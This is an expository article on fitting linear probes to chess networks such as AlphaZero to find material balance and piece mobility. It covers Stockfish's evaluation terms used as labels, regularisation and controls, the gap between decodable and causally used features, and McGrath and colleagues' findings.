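# Probing chess models for material balance and piece activity

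## Chess evaluation and linear probes

A linear probe is a small regression model that predicts a property of an input from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers have fitted such probes to several chess-playing networks to look for properties including material (who has more or better pieces) and activity (how much the pieces can do from where they stand). For decades, programmers wrote rules for both into chess programs by hand. The networks that have largely replaced those rules train on games or positions and have no parts labeled "material" or "activity", so researchers have to search a network's internal numbers to find out whether it computes these quantities.

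### Material and activity

By convention, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no value because a player who loses it has lost the game. Material balance is one side's total minus the other's. If White has a queen, a rook and five pawns (19 points) and Black has a queen, a bishop, a knight and five pawns (20 points), the balance is −1 from White's side. These values are not part of the rules. They are averages over many positions, and a piece may be worth much more or less in a given position.

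Material count can misjudge a position largely because it ignores how active the pieces are. A rook on h1 with its own pawn on h2 and its own king on g1 cannot move, while a knight on e5 can reach up to eight squares, yet the rook counts for two points more. So a player may give up a rook for a knight, or a pawn for nothing, to get the remaining pieces onto good squares while the opponent's extra material is idle. If an attack on the king comes quickly enough, the extra material never matters. Such positions are hard to judge because material advantages tend to last, while a lead in activity often fades as the other side brings its pieces out. The usual measure of activity is mobility, a score computed from the number of squares the pieces can reach, normally one side's minus the other's.

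The side with more material usually has more mobility too. An extra rook, for example, adds 5 points of material and up to 14 reachable squares. A researcher who reports finding mobility inside a network therefore needs to show that material alone doesn't explain the result.

### From hand-written to learned evaluation

An evaluation function takes a chess position and returns a number that estimates how good the position is for one side. A program cannot search to the end of most games, so it searches some moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches and works back to the most promising move. People used to write these functions by hand. Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, added up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and other features, and a programmer could read the code for each.

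In a learned evaluation function, people choose the network's structure and training sets its parameters. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained on games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves played and the results of those games, without using human games or piece values. Stockfish adopted a network in version 12, and *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) reports that the change immediately raised its Elo rating by 80 points. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, an 80-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%.

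According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Stockfish's learned network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor and evaluate every position in the search, while the much larger network in the engine Leela Chess Zero needs a graphics processor and evaluates far fewer positions.

A network is a chain of layers. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8×8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Further grids encode information such as castling rights and earlier positions. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer's outputs for a given position are its activations. AlphaZero has 20 main layers with 8×8×256 = 16,384 activations each. After the last main layer, the network splits into a value head, which outputs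 the expected result of the game, and a policy head, which outputs a probability for each possible move.

### The probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points of a network without disturbing it. To make one for chess, a researcher runs the network on a large set of positions, records the activations of one layer, and works out a concept label for each position, for example its mobility score. The researcher then fits a linear regression from activations to labels and leaves the network as it was:

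prediction = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. For a label with two values, such as whether White has a queen, logistic regression turns the same sum into a probability:

probability of "yes" = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If each position is a point in a space with one axis per activation, the weight vector w is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. Researchers call it the concept direction. For a yes/no label, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the probe as a flat surface with the "yes" positions on one side and the "no" positions on the other.

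With 16,384 weights to adjust, a regression can fit chance patterns in its training positions. To reduce this overfitting, researchers usually minimise the prediction error plus λ times a penalty on the weights, where λ is a constant tuned on a separate validation set. An L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes many weights exactly zero, so the probe uses only a few activations. An L2 penalty (ridge regression), the sum of the weights' squares, shrinks all the weights but seldom makes any exactly zero. McGrath and colleagues used L1, and Pálsson and Björnsson used L2.

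An L1 penalty affects what a probe can find. Counting material exactly from the piece grids takes about 600 weights, one for each square where each kind of piece other than the king can stand, for both sides. The penalty increases with the absolute size of every weight, so an L1 probe can score poorly on a quantity that a network spreads over many activations, even when those activations fully encode it. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar case in which a network marks a capturable queen on the queen's own square. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often left open to capture, and miss the rest.

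### Scores

A probe should be scored on positions it was not trained on. At a minimum, this requires removing exact duplicates between the training and test sets. Assigning each game entirely to one set gives a stricter test than shuffling positions, because two positions a move apart in the same game share nearly all their pieces.

For numerical labels the common score is r², the share of the label's variance that the probe predicts:

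r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their mean)

The following numbers are invented. Five test positions have mobility labels with a mean of 0:

| Position | Label | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| E | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 3. The squared distances from the mean are 16 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 9 = 30, so r² = 1 − 3/30 = 0.9. A probe that predicted 0 every time would score 0, and one that did worse than the mean would score below 0. The result depends on both the probe and the test positions. If the five labels had been 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, the same errors would have given 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so an r² from positions with large differences in mobility is not directly comparable with one from quiet, even positions.

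For yes/no labels, the score is accuracy, usually on a balanced set with as many "yes" as "no" positions, where guessing gives 50%. Without balancing, a probe that always answered "yes" would be 90% accurate on a concept present in 90% of positions. McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect (twice the accuracy, minus one). Pálsson and Björnsson report it unscaled, so their 0.8 is equivalent to a rescaled 0.6. McGrath and colleagues concede that there is no threshold score at which a concept counts as present, and put more trust in sharp rises from one layer, or one stage of training, to another.

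### Why a layer cannot add information

It is tempting to read a rise in r² from layer to layer as the network finding out more about the position. In the sense of information theory that cannot happen. A layer sees only the output of the layer before it, and the data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does:

if X → Y → Z, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

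where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Mobility is a function of the position and the input grids contain the whole position, so the input already determines mobility completely. Later layers can preserve that information or lose some of it.

A network's layers can change how hard information is to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time to run. A linear probe can compute only one weighted sum, so its score measures how much of the label that sum can recover.

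Material balance is a weighted sum of the input grids (9 for each own queen, −9 for each enemy queen, and so on), so a linear probe can compute it directly from the input. Mobility also depends on how pieces are placed relative to each other. A rook on a1 of an otherwise empty board reaches 14 squares, and a friendly pawn on a2 blocks seven of them, but the same pawn blocks none if the rook is on h8. A sum with one fixed weight per piece and square can't represent this interaction. If a linear probe reads mobility better from a middle layer than from the input, the layers in between have done some of the work of combining information across squares.

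### Controls

The most direct control is a probe on the raw input, which checks whether the label was linearly available from the start. A plain piece count was, so a high score at layer 10 shows only that the count is still readable there. For mobility, the useful measure is how much the layer's probe improves on the input probe.

That margin could still come from the network's architecture, since layers with random weights also mix neighbouring squares and give a regression many new combinations to use. On handwritten digits, for example, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Probing an untrained copy of the network controls for this, because whatever the trained network scores above the copy is due to training.

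Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests this on ELMo, a language network, by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same each time the word occurs. A probe can only succeed on this task by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one had ample capacity to reach its score by memorising.

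The chess version of the control task is weaker than it looks, because McGrath and colleagues drew an independent random number for each position. No probe can predict such numbers on new positions, so a score near zero mainly rules out leaks between training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond word-level properties. A closer match in chess would assign random values to something that recurs across positions, such as a pawn structure. The result would still need careful interpretation. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, accuracy fell substantially, so the control score also depends on the network's activations.

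### Simple and powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's result is part of a longer dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for using the best-performing probe available, whatever its complexity. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations hold about a label, every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, asking whether the activations encode the concept or the probe has learned the task makes no sense, because the two are equivalent.

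The argument is sound for the quantity it defines, but in chess that quantity can fail to distinguish one layer from another. The ideal probe for mobility would reconstruct the board and count the moves, so it would score perfectly on the raw input and on every later layer from which the board is recoverable. Pimentel and colleagues accept the parallel consequence for language, that a network's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. A linear probe provides a crude definition, in which a concept is easy to extract if a single weighted sum of the activations can compute it.

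A linear probe can miss information that a network encodes. Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly on it and non-linear probes did well. This looked like evidence of a non-linear encoding, but the linear probes had failed because of their labels. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) recounts that a linear probe succeeded after the researcher Neel Nanda changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player to move.

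Pálsson and Björnsson showed that a linear probe can miss information a network holds, in a case where better labels would not obviously have helped. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. During training, a linear probe's accuracy on whether White has a queen rose and then fell in the 32-number layer, while accuracy on the same question in the rebuilt position was rising or already at 100%. The network rebuilt the position from those 32 numbers alone, so they must have contained the information. A probe with two small hidden layers followed the true trend. Pálsson and Björnsson call the set-up somewhat contrived, and AlphaZero, with 16,384 activations per layer, has no such need to compress positions, but a small network like Stockfish's may well have to.

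It seems reasonable to treat a high linear probe score as evidence that a layer encodes a feature in an accessible form, but not to treat a low score as evidence that the feature is absent. Adding a non-linear probe helps if the same probe is also run on the raw input. If it scores as well on the input as on the layer, the probe is probably computing the feature itself.

### Decodable, associated, used

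A well-controlled probe score shows only that a quantity is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe predicts it on new positions better than the controls do. It does not show whether the quantity is associated with the evaluation or used by the network, though the three are easy to confuse. A quantity is associated with the evaluation if the two rise and fall together across positions. A researcher can check this by regressing the value head's output on the concept labels, without looking inside the network. A quantity is used if the network's evaluation or choice of move depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention on the activations, weights or training data to see how play changes.

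How well a probe can decode information from a layer can differ from how much the model uses that information there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image network that counts objects. In its last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for image regions containing objects, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the same regions did affect the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction used by a probe for true and false statements in a language model into smaller features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

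Part of the trouble lies in how regression assigns weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that along each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated axes along which they vary) a ridge probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary gets a large weight from a trace of chance covariance. They tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with people's birth years, by copying the activation along the probe's direction from one person's name to another's and checking whether the predicted decade followed. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years better (squared error 0.067 against 0.251 for ridge), but copying along its direction achieved nothing: the error in the predicted decade stayed at 13.7, the same as with no intervention.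 The ridge direction brought it down to 7.1. The comparison flatters both probes a little, since they were scored on the examples they were fitted to and the ridge penalty was the one that made the intervention work best. Still, a direction from an unpenalised probe is a poor guide to what a network uses.

None of these networks plays chess, so how often the gap occurs in chess models has to be tested. Chess also makes the intervention awkward. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations. If the evaluation then moves as predicted, that is evidence that the direction influences it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this change may affect several features at once or work through a path the network does not normally use. McGrath and colleagues add that it may produce activations unlike those from any real position.

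Editing the position avoids that problem, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. Moving a rook from behind its own pawns to an open file changes mobility but not material, though it may also create threats or expose the king. Removing a knight changes the material balance and almost always changes mobility too.

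## How positions are labelled for material and piece activity

A probe is fitted to labels, so its score depends on how researchers turn positions into numbers. McGrath and colleagues allow labels from any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Researchers mostly count pieces, record the sub-scores of an old engine with a hand-written evaluation, or write their own yes/no tests. Some studies use other sources, such as test positions sorted by theme (for DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer), a set of 172 labels (for Maia-2), or engine scores split into two classes (for generating commentary on games).

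### Counts and yes/no tests

A piece count is the least disputable label. It can be a separate difference for each piece type, such as one pawn more and one knight fewer, or a single sum using the conventional piece values. The sum loses information because different sets of pieces can have the same total. For example, a rook and a pawn against a bishop and a knight is 6 points to 6, so the balance is zero even though the two sides have no piece type in common.

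For a yes/no test, the researcher writes a function that returns 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a bishop-pair function, which returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. They wrote 116 custom concepts, including forks, pins, contested files and many features of pawn structure. Several of these relate to activity, since a pinned piece has few moves or none, but each covers only one cause of good or bad activity and doesn't measure its degree. Rare conditions also provide less training data. After they balanced "yes" and "no" positions, the smallest training set for a yes/no concept had 50,363 positions, compared with 100,000 for the numerical ones.

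### Stockfish's sub-scores

Mobility and similar quantities need a more elaborate function, which chess programmers had already written. Stockfish 8 makes its sub-scores available, and McGrath and colleagues used 13 of them as labels: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and the total. They chose version 8 so that they could relate their results to earlier observations. Anyone who wants these labels today has to run an old version because, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, dropped the hand-written evaluation.

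The code gives each piece one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame. The values below are in the engine's internal units and come from a late version of the hand-written evaluation. Developers often retuned these values, so Stockfish 8's differ somewhat.

| Piece | Middlegame | Endgame | Endgame value in pawns | Conventional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 126 | 208 | 1 | 1 |
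| Knight | 781 | 854 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Bishop | 825 | 915 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Rook | 1276 | 1380 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Queen | 2538 | 2682 | 12.9 | 9 |

Pawns are worth less here, relative to other pieces, than in the conventional count, probably in part because Stockfish scores much of what pawns contribute under other headings, such as passed pawns. The two scales can therefore put different sides ahead. With a knight against four pawns, the conventional count puts the pawns ahead by 4 to 3, while these endgame values put the knight ahead by 854 to 832.

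Stockfish blends the two values according to how many pieces are left. In the forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, Eelco de Groot explains that the weighting changes linearly between two limits. With N for the middlegame values of all the knights, bishops, rooks and queens on the board added together, the calculation is:

p = (N − 3915) / (15258 − 3915), held between 0 and 1

score = p × middlegame score + (1 − p) × endgame score

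With the values in the table, N is 16,604 at the start of the game, so p = 1 and only the middlegame score counts. If the players exchange only queens, N drops to 11,528 and p to 0.67, and an extra pawn is worth about 153. McGrath and colleagues focus on the phase-adjusted scores because Stockfish uses those in its evaluation.

The material label probably depends on where the pieces stand as well as which pieces are on the board. In Stockfish's 2022 source code, one table has an entry for every piece on every square, and each entry is the piece's value plus a bonus or penalty for that square. A "material" score that adds up these entries rises when a knight moves from the corner to the center. The version 8 score likely works this way too. An easy test for any version is to move one knight from a1 to e5 and check whether the material score changes.

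A knight can reach two squares from a1 and up to eight from e5, so a material label that scores a knight higher on e5 than on a1 will correlate with mobility even when the number of pieces stays the same. A researcher who wants to compare material with activity should therefore label material by counting only the pieces.

**Imbalance.** This score covers combinations of pieces. A post in the Lichess forum thread *Value of pieces* describes it as a score for each pair of a side's own piece types and for each pair of an own type with an enemy type. In symbols, White's part is

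Σ nᵢ (aᵢⱼ nⱼ + bᵢⱼ mⱼ)

where n stands for White's piece counts, m for Black's, and a and b for tuned constants. The sum runs over each pair of types i and j once. The code treats the bishop pair as an additional type of piece, which a side has if it owns more than one bishop. In the 2022 version, Stockfish subtracts Black's sum from White's and divides by 16. A 2019 version of the source code by Romstad, Costalba and colleagues uses the same imbalance for the middlegame and the endgame, so blending by phase leaves it unchanged.

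Stockfish scores mobility by counting the squares that each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks within a permitted area, then looking up the bonus for that count. Each type of piece has its own table, with separate middlegame and endgame values. A bishop's first few squares may be worth much more than its last few, and the table can give a trapped piece a negative score, so a probe trained on this label learns a nonlinear function of the square count.

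The permitted area leaves out squares that are of little use to the piece. In *Excluding squares from mobility*, Brausch lists his own engine's rules, which exclude squares that enemy pawns attack and squares holding the side's own pawns if those pawns are blocked or on the second rank. The rules about a side's own pawns are needed because engines usually count a square as attacked even if a friendly piece stands on it. Stockfish excludes similar squares, as well as the square of the side's own king.

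The Chessprogramming wiki's *Space* page describes **space** as the number of safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, from a side's second rank to its fourth. Squares behind one of the side's own pawns count twice, and Stockfish then multiplies the result by another factor. Space is related to activity, but it measures room for pieces and gives little information about where they are. Late versions of Stockfish compute it only while N is at least 11,551. Exchanging queens from the full set lowers N to 11,528, which sets the label to zero. A probe can therefore get part of its score on space by detecting whether enough pieces are left.

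A few endings need separate treatment. For some combinations of pieces, Romstad and colleagues' code replaces the standard evaluation with a special function, so there may be no mobility score to record. For others, it scales the total score. With rook and bishop against rook, which is often a draw, it divides the score by four, but the material label still shows a full extra bishop. A network that has learned from results would rate such a position close to equal, so a mismatch between its evaluation and the material label would not be evidence that it had miscounted the material.

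### Mine, opponent and total

McGrath and colleagues record many of the Stockfish scores in separate versions for White and Black, along with a total. With White to move in the middlegame, for example:

total threats = White's threats − Black's threats

One side's activity score is a poor label because it falls as the game goes on. Both players have many mobile pieces at move 20 and few in a rook ending, so a probe for White's mobility could do well by estimating how many pieces remain. Subtracting the other side's score removes much of this effect.

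The sign of the total has to suit the network's input. AlphaZero's input is oriented toward the side to move: the grids hold "my" pieces and "the opponent's" pieces, and with Black to move the board is turned around. The natural total is therefore mine minus the opponent's. If a researcher uses White minus Black instead, the label becomes

White − Black = s × (mine − opponent's), where s is +1 with White to move and −1 with Black to move

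and a linear probe can't multiply the side to move by the piece count. Suppose White and Black are on move equally often, and the player to move is ahead as often as behind by the same amounts. Then the label has no correlation with any piece input, and the best linear probe on the raw board has an r² of about 0, on a quantity that any beginner can work out. The Othello-GPT probes with "black" and "white" labels had run into the same problem.

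### A worked position

White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on f8 and pawns on e7, f7, g7 and h7. White's material is 5 + 3 = 8 and Black's is 3 + 4 = 7.

The rook on d1 can move to 12 squares, five along the rank (a1, b1, c1, e1 and f1) and seven on the file (d2 to d8). The bishop on f8 can't move because its own pawns are on e7 and g7. If the e-pawn were on e6 instead, the bishop could move to e7, d6, c5, b4 or a3, and the material would be the same.

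With the exclusions, the rook loses one square in each case, because the pawn guards d6 from e7 and d5 from e6. The squares beyond the guarded one still count, since the rule removes only the guarded square. The bishop loses e7 and g7, where it only protects pawns that haven't moved. White's pawns guard none of the five squares on the bishop's open diagonal.

| | Pawn on e7 | Pawn on e6 |
|---|---|---|
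| Material, White − Black | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| Mobility, plain count | 12 − 0 = 12 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Mobility, with exclusions | 11 − 0 = 11 | 11 − 5 = 6 |

The choice between the two ways of counting hardly matters here. Switching from square counts to Stockfish's bonuses could matter more, because a bishop that can reach five squares is useful, while one that can reach none is trapped.

Stockfish's material label would also differ from the count of 8 to 7. The middlegame values of a rook and a bishop total 1276 + 825 = 2101, below the lower limit of 3915, so p = 0 and only the endgame values apply. White has 1380 + 3 × 208 = 2004 and Black has 915 + 4 × 208 = 1747, so White leads by 257, or about 1.24 pawns. If the label includes bonuses for squares, it will change a little when the pawn moves from e7 to e6, even though the material is the same.

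### What a probe can get from the raw board

A piece count is a weighted sum of the raw board's 0/1 inputs, so a linear probe on the raw board can reach r² = 1, and no layer of any network can improve on that baseline. This is still true if the count includes a bonus for each square, because the sum remains linear. The weight for a knight on e5, for example, becomes the knight's value plus the bonus for e5.

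Phase blending breaks the linearity because the formula multiplies p, which depends on the pieces, by a score that also depends on them. An extra pawn counts 126 with all the pieces on the board and 208 in a bare ending, but a linear probe has one fixed weight for a pawn on e4, which has to fall somewhere in between. Imbalance is also nonlinear, since it multiplies piece counts by each other. A linear probe on the raw board may therefore fall short of r² = 1 on these two labels, even though both are largely or wholly about material, and a network layer could beat it without encoding anything about activity.

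Mobility is not linear in the inputs, because pieces block each other's lines. In the worked position, moving Black's pawn from e7 to e6 adds 5 to the bishop's mobility. With the bishop off the board, the same move adds nothing, whereas a linear function would change by the same amount in both cases.

A linear probe can still predict much of a position's mobility from the raw board by giving each piece on each square a weight equal to the average number of squares such a piece reaches from there. Knights reach more squares from the center than from the edge, a bishop on an empty board reaches 7 squares from a corner and 13 from a central square, and queens reach more than any other piece. This estimate leaves out blocking by other pieces, which is the part of mobility that a layer's activations can add information about.

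An L1 penalty lowers the raw-board score for material, by an amount that depends on how often each input is active. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and a piece of value v stands on a certain square in a fraction q of positions. Minimising the mean squared error plus λ times the absolute weights then gives

weight = v − λ / (2q(1 − q)), or 0 if this is negative

For numerical labels, McGrath and colleagues chose λ from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01. If the label is measured in pawns, the correct weight for a player's own knight on a1 is 3. If such a knight appears there in one position out of 1,000, the penalty at λ = 0.003 reduces the weight by about 1.5, or half the knight's value. At λ = 0.01 the reduction would be about 5, so the weight is zero and knights on a1 don't affect the probe's output. The reduction is much smaller for commonly occupied squares. For a square with such a knight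 in 20% of positions (q = 0.2), it is only about 0.03 at λ = 0.01.

Real inputs are correlated, so these numbers are only a guide. The label's unit also matters. If material is measured in hundredths of a pawn, the knight's correct weight is 300, and subtracting 1.5 or 5 makes no practical difference.

A later layer might hold a material count in a handful of activations that vary in every position. The sparse probe's penalty would barely affect those, so its score would be higher than on the raw board. The rise would show that the network had gathered the count into fewer numbers, even though the count was already linear in the raw board. Running an unpenalised or ridge probe on the raw board as well would distinguish this case from one where the board doesn't give the quantity linearly. This would take little compute, since the current position has only 12 × 64 = 768 piece inputs and the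 training sets have 100,000 positions.

### Separating mobility from material

The side with more pieces usually has more moves, so a probe may score well on mobility by detecting material balance. If the two labels have a correlation of 0.7 across a set of positions (an invented number), a probe that uses only material balance can reach an r² of 0.49 on mobility. The correlation is likely to be highest in sets with many positions where one side is a rook or a queen ahead.

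One way to separate activity from material is to compare only positions in which the two sides have equal material. Matching the count of every piece type is best, because different pieces can add up to the same total, such as a rook and pawn against a bishop and knight. The material balance is then constant and can't predict anything. However, this excludes every position where one player has given up material for activity, which is where the distinction matters most to a chess player. Mobility also varies less when material is level, so errors of the same size give a lower r².

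A researcher who wants to keep the unequal positions can instead remove the part of mobility that material predicts. The first step is to regress the mobility label on the differences in piece counts, using the training positions only:

predicted mobility = a + b₁ Δpawns + b₂ Δknights + b₃ Δbishops + b₄ Δrooks + b₅ Δqueens

The new label is the actual mobility minus this prediction. Suppose the regression gives 9 squares for a rook, 6 for a bishop and 0 for pawns, with a = 0. In the worked position White has one more rook and one fewer bishop, so the predicted lead is 9 − 6 = 3. Subtracting 3 from the plain counts of 12 and 7 gives labels of 9 and 4. White's pieces are more active than expected from the material in both versions, and much more so when the bishop is shut in.

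The regression works less well if the number of squares a piece typically reaches changes during the game. A rook typically reaches few squares in the opening and many once the pawns are gone, so a single coefficient for rooks will be too high early on and too low later. This leaves some material information in the new label. Fitting the regression separately for positions with many, some and few pieces would remove most of it.

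McGrath and colleagues describe two controls, the raw input and random labels. Neither control uses either remedy, but the raw-input control partly serves the same purpose. Material balance is a linear function of the board, so a linear probe with access to the whole board can already recover it. If a probe on a layer predicts mobility better than that probe does, the gain can't come from material balance alone. The sparse penalty weakens this argument because a sparse probe on the raw board may have recovered material only in part. Some of the gain on mobility could then come from the layer making material easier to recover.

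### Judgement and tactics

Engines compute their labels from features that people chose and numbers that people tuned to win games. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20151222-1002* records a change that Alain Savard made to Stockfish's mobility bonuses in December 2015, the year before version 8. Until then, all types of piece shared one pair of scaling factors, 266 for the middlegame and 334 for the endgame. Savard's tuning gave each type its own pair, such as 298 and 353 for rooks and 249 and 328 for bishops. Developers accepted the change after it passed a series of fast test games. The middlegame factor for rooks rose by 12% because the program played better that way, so the same rook would count differently in mobility labels computed before and after the change.

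The exclusions have a similar history. Brausch had wanted for years to discount squares guarded by enemy pawns, and he reports that an earlier version of his rule on blocked pawns had gained no Elo. Playing strength is a sensible standard for a chess program, but it applies to the evaluation as a whole, so a mobility bonus may end up larger than it should be because it makes up for something the other terms leave out. The bonus that produces the strongest play is therefore not necessarily the best measure of how active a piece is.

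Programmers don't agree on what counts as activity either. The engine Fruit 2.1 has a weight called "Piece Activity" next to the mobility table in its source file *eval.cpp*. Players use the word more broadly than any of these programs do. They call a rook active if it ties down two defenders, even if it has few squares to go to. If a probe scores low on Stockfish's mobility, the network may not represent activity, or it may represent it differently from Stockfish. Using more than one label, such as a plain square count beside the engine's bonus, at least shows whether the result depends on one program's tuning.

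All these labels also describe the position as it stands. According to the encyclopedia article *Evaluation function*, a static evaluation doesn't consider possible moves and is inaccurate when there are tactical threats. A small change to the worked position shows how inaccurate it can be. If the e-pawn stays on e7 and Black's bishop is on g4 instead of f8, material is still 8 to 7, and White leads in plain mobility by 12 to 9. White can checkmate with the rook on d8 if it is White's turn, but if it is Black's turn, the bishop can take the rook without loss, making the material 3 to 7. From White's side, the labels for material and plain mobility are the same in both cases.

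To predict results accurately, a network should treat these two positions as opposites. If its later layers encode the material balance after the capture, a probe for the current count may do worse on those layers, even though they represent the material situation better than the label does. It therefore helps to score probes separately on quiet positions, where no capture or check changes much, and on tactical ones. If the two scores differ, the labels are a likely source of the error.

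## AlphaZero: where material and mobility can be read from its layers

McGrath and colleagues prepared the Stockfish labels and custom tests described above to study AlphaZero, fitting probes to every layer of the network at many points in its training. Researchers have since reused the method on other chess networks. The study appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in revised form in *PNAS* in 2022. The two versions sometimes use the same name for different material scores, so it takes some care to tell which score each plot shows.

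### The experiment

AlphaZero began with random weights and trained for a million steps. Each step adjusted the network using 4,096 positions from its recent games against itself. McGrath and colleagues kept copies of the network, known as checkpoints, from many stages of training.

The network's 20 main layers are residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

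z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_d stands for the 16,384 activations after block d. Each block adds its output to the earlier activations, so information remains unless a later block cancels or obscures it. Each block contains two convolutions, which combine every square with its immediate neighbors, so information travels about two squares per block. A rook on a1 is seven squares from h1, so the network needs about four blocks to relate the two squares. Labels that depend on long open lines should therefore become readable gradually over the first few blocks.

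The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues sampled 100,000 positions for training on the numerical labels, 30,000 for choosing the penalty, and 30,000 for testing. They used the same human positions for every checkpoint because AlphaZero's own games changed as it improved. Since the positions and the fitting procedure were fixed, any change in score between checkpoints must come from the network.

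Positions from the same game could fall in both the training and test sets, so a test position could have a near-copy in the training set. The effect should be small. If a game has about 80 positions, 100,000 games contain about 8 million, and the training set holds one in 80 of them. The chance that it includes the position just before or just after a given test position is therefore about 1 in 40.

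McGrath and colleagues trained a separate L1-penalized probe for each combination of label, layer and checkpoint. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

### How to read the plots

The results for each label form a grid, with the layer along one axis and the training step along the other. McGrath and colleagues call these grids "what–when–where plots". Each plot shows where in the network and when in training a label becomes readable.

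Two edges of the grid act as controls. Layer 0 is the raw input, and training step 0 is a network with random weights. If the score is high along both edges, the label was easy to read from the start. If it is low along both edges but high elsewhere, training made the label easier to read.

The journal version also gives a formal meaning to a rise in r², using a measure called *predictive V-information*: how much the activations improve the predictions of an observer with limited means. For one who predicts a label c with a linear function and assumes errors of fixed variance σ², the improvement is

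(variance of c − mean squared error) / 2σ² = r² × variance of c / 2σ²

So for a given label, doubling the r² of the best linear function means doubling the information that a linear observer can use. A probe with an L1 penalty is usually a little worse than the best linear function, and sometimes much worse, so the plotted r² is a lower bound on the best r².

In many of the plots, the score is low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and often stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, it rises quickly with depth and then levels off, typically after block 10. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks choose moves or compute features that the study's labels don't cover.

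### Piece counts

The number of pieces each side has can be read from the raw input and from every layer, at every stage of training. McGrath and colleagues find this unsurprising because the input grids show the pieces directly.

Their result for the difference between the two counts is odder. A probe can predict the difference only after the network is trained, and predicts it better from deeper layers, even though an unpenalized probe could compute it exactly from the raw input. The probe could not do this if the label were White's count minus Black's, but that is probably not the cause, because the journal version defines its piece-count differences as the current player's count minus the opponent's.

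McGrath and colleagues blame the probe's sparsity penalty, which limits the probe to a small part of the input. They don't explain why each side's count is still readable under the same penalty. One likely reason is that each count falls as the game goes on, so a probe can estimate it from a few inputs that show how far the game has gone, such as whether the rooks and queens are still on their starting squares. These inputs are of little use for estimating the difference between the counts, since both tend to fall together.

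An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one side's material has a standard deviation of 10 points across the test positions, and the difference between the two sides' material has a standard deviation of 2. An estimate with a typical error of 2 points would then have an r² of 1 − 4/100 = 0.96 for one side's material, but 1 − 4/4 = 0 for the difference.

So the rise during training means that trained layers hold the material balance in fewer activations, not that training made it available. One would expect this if later computations depend on the balance, but a probe can't test whether they do.

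### Mobility, space and the total score

McGrath and colleagues plot the probe scores for mobility in their supplement but give no r² in the text. They report that the scores for mobility, king safety and threats all rise sharply at about 32,000 training steps. They also plot the scores for space in the supplement but don't discuss them in the article.

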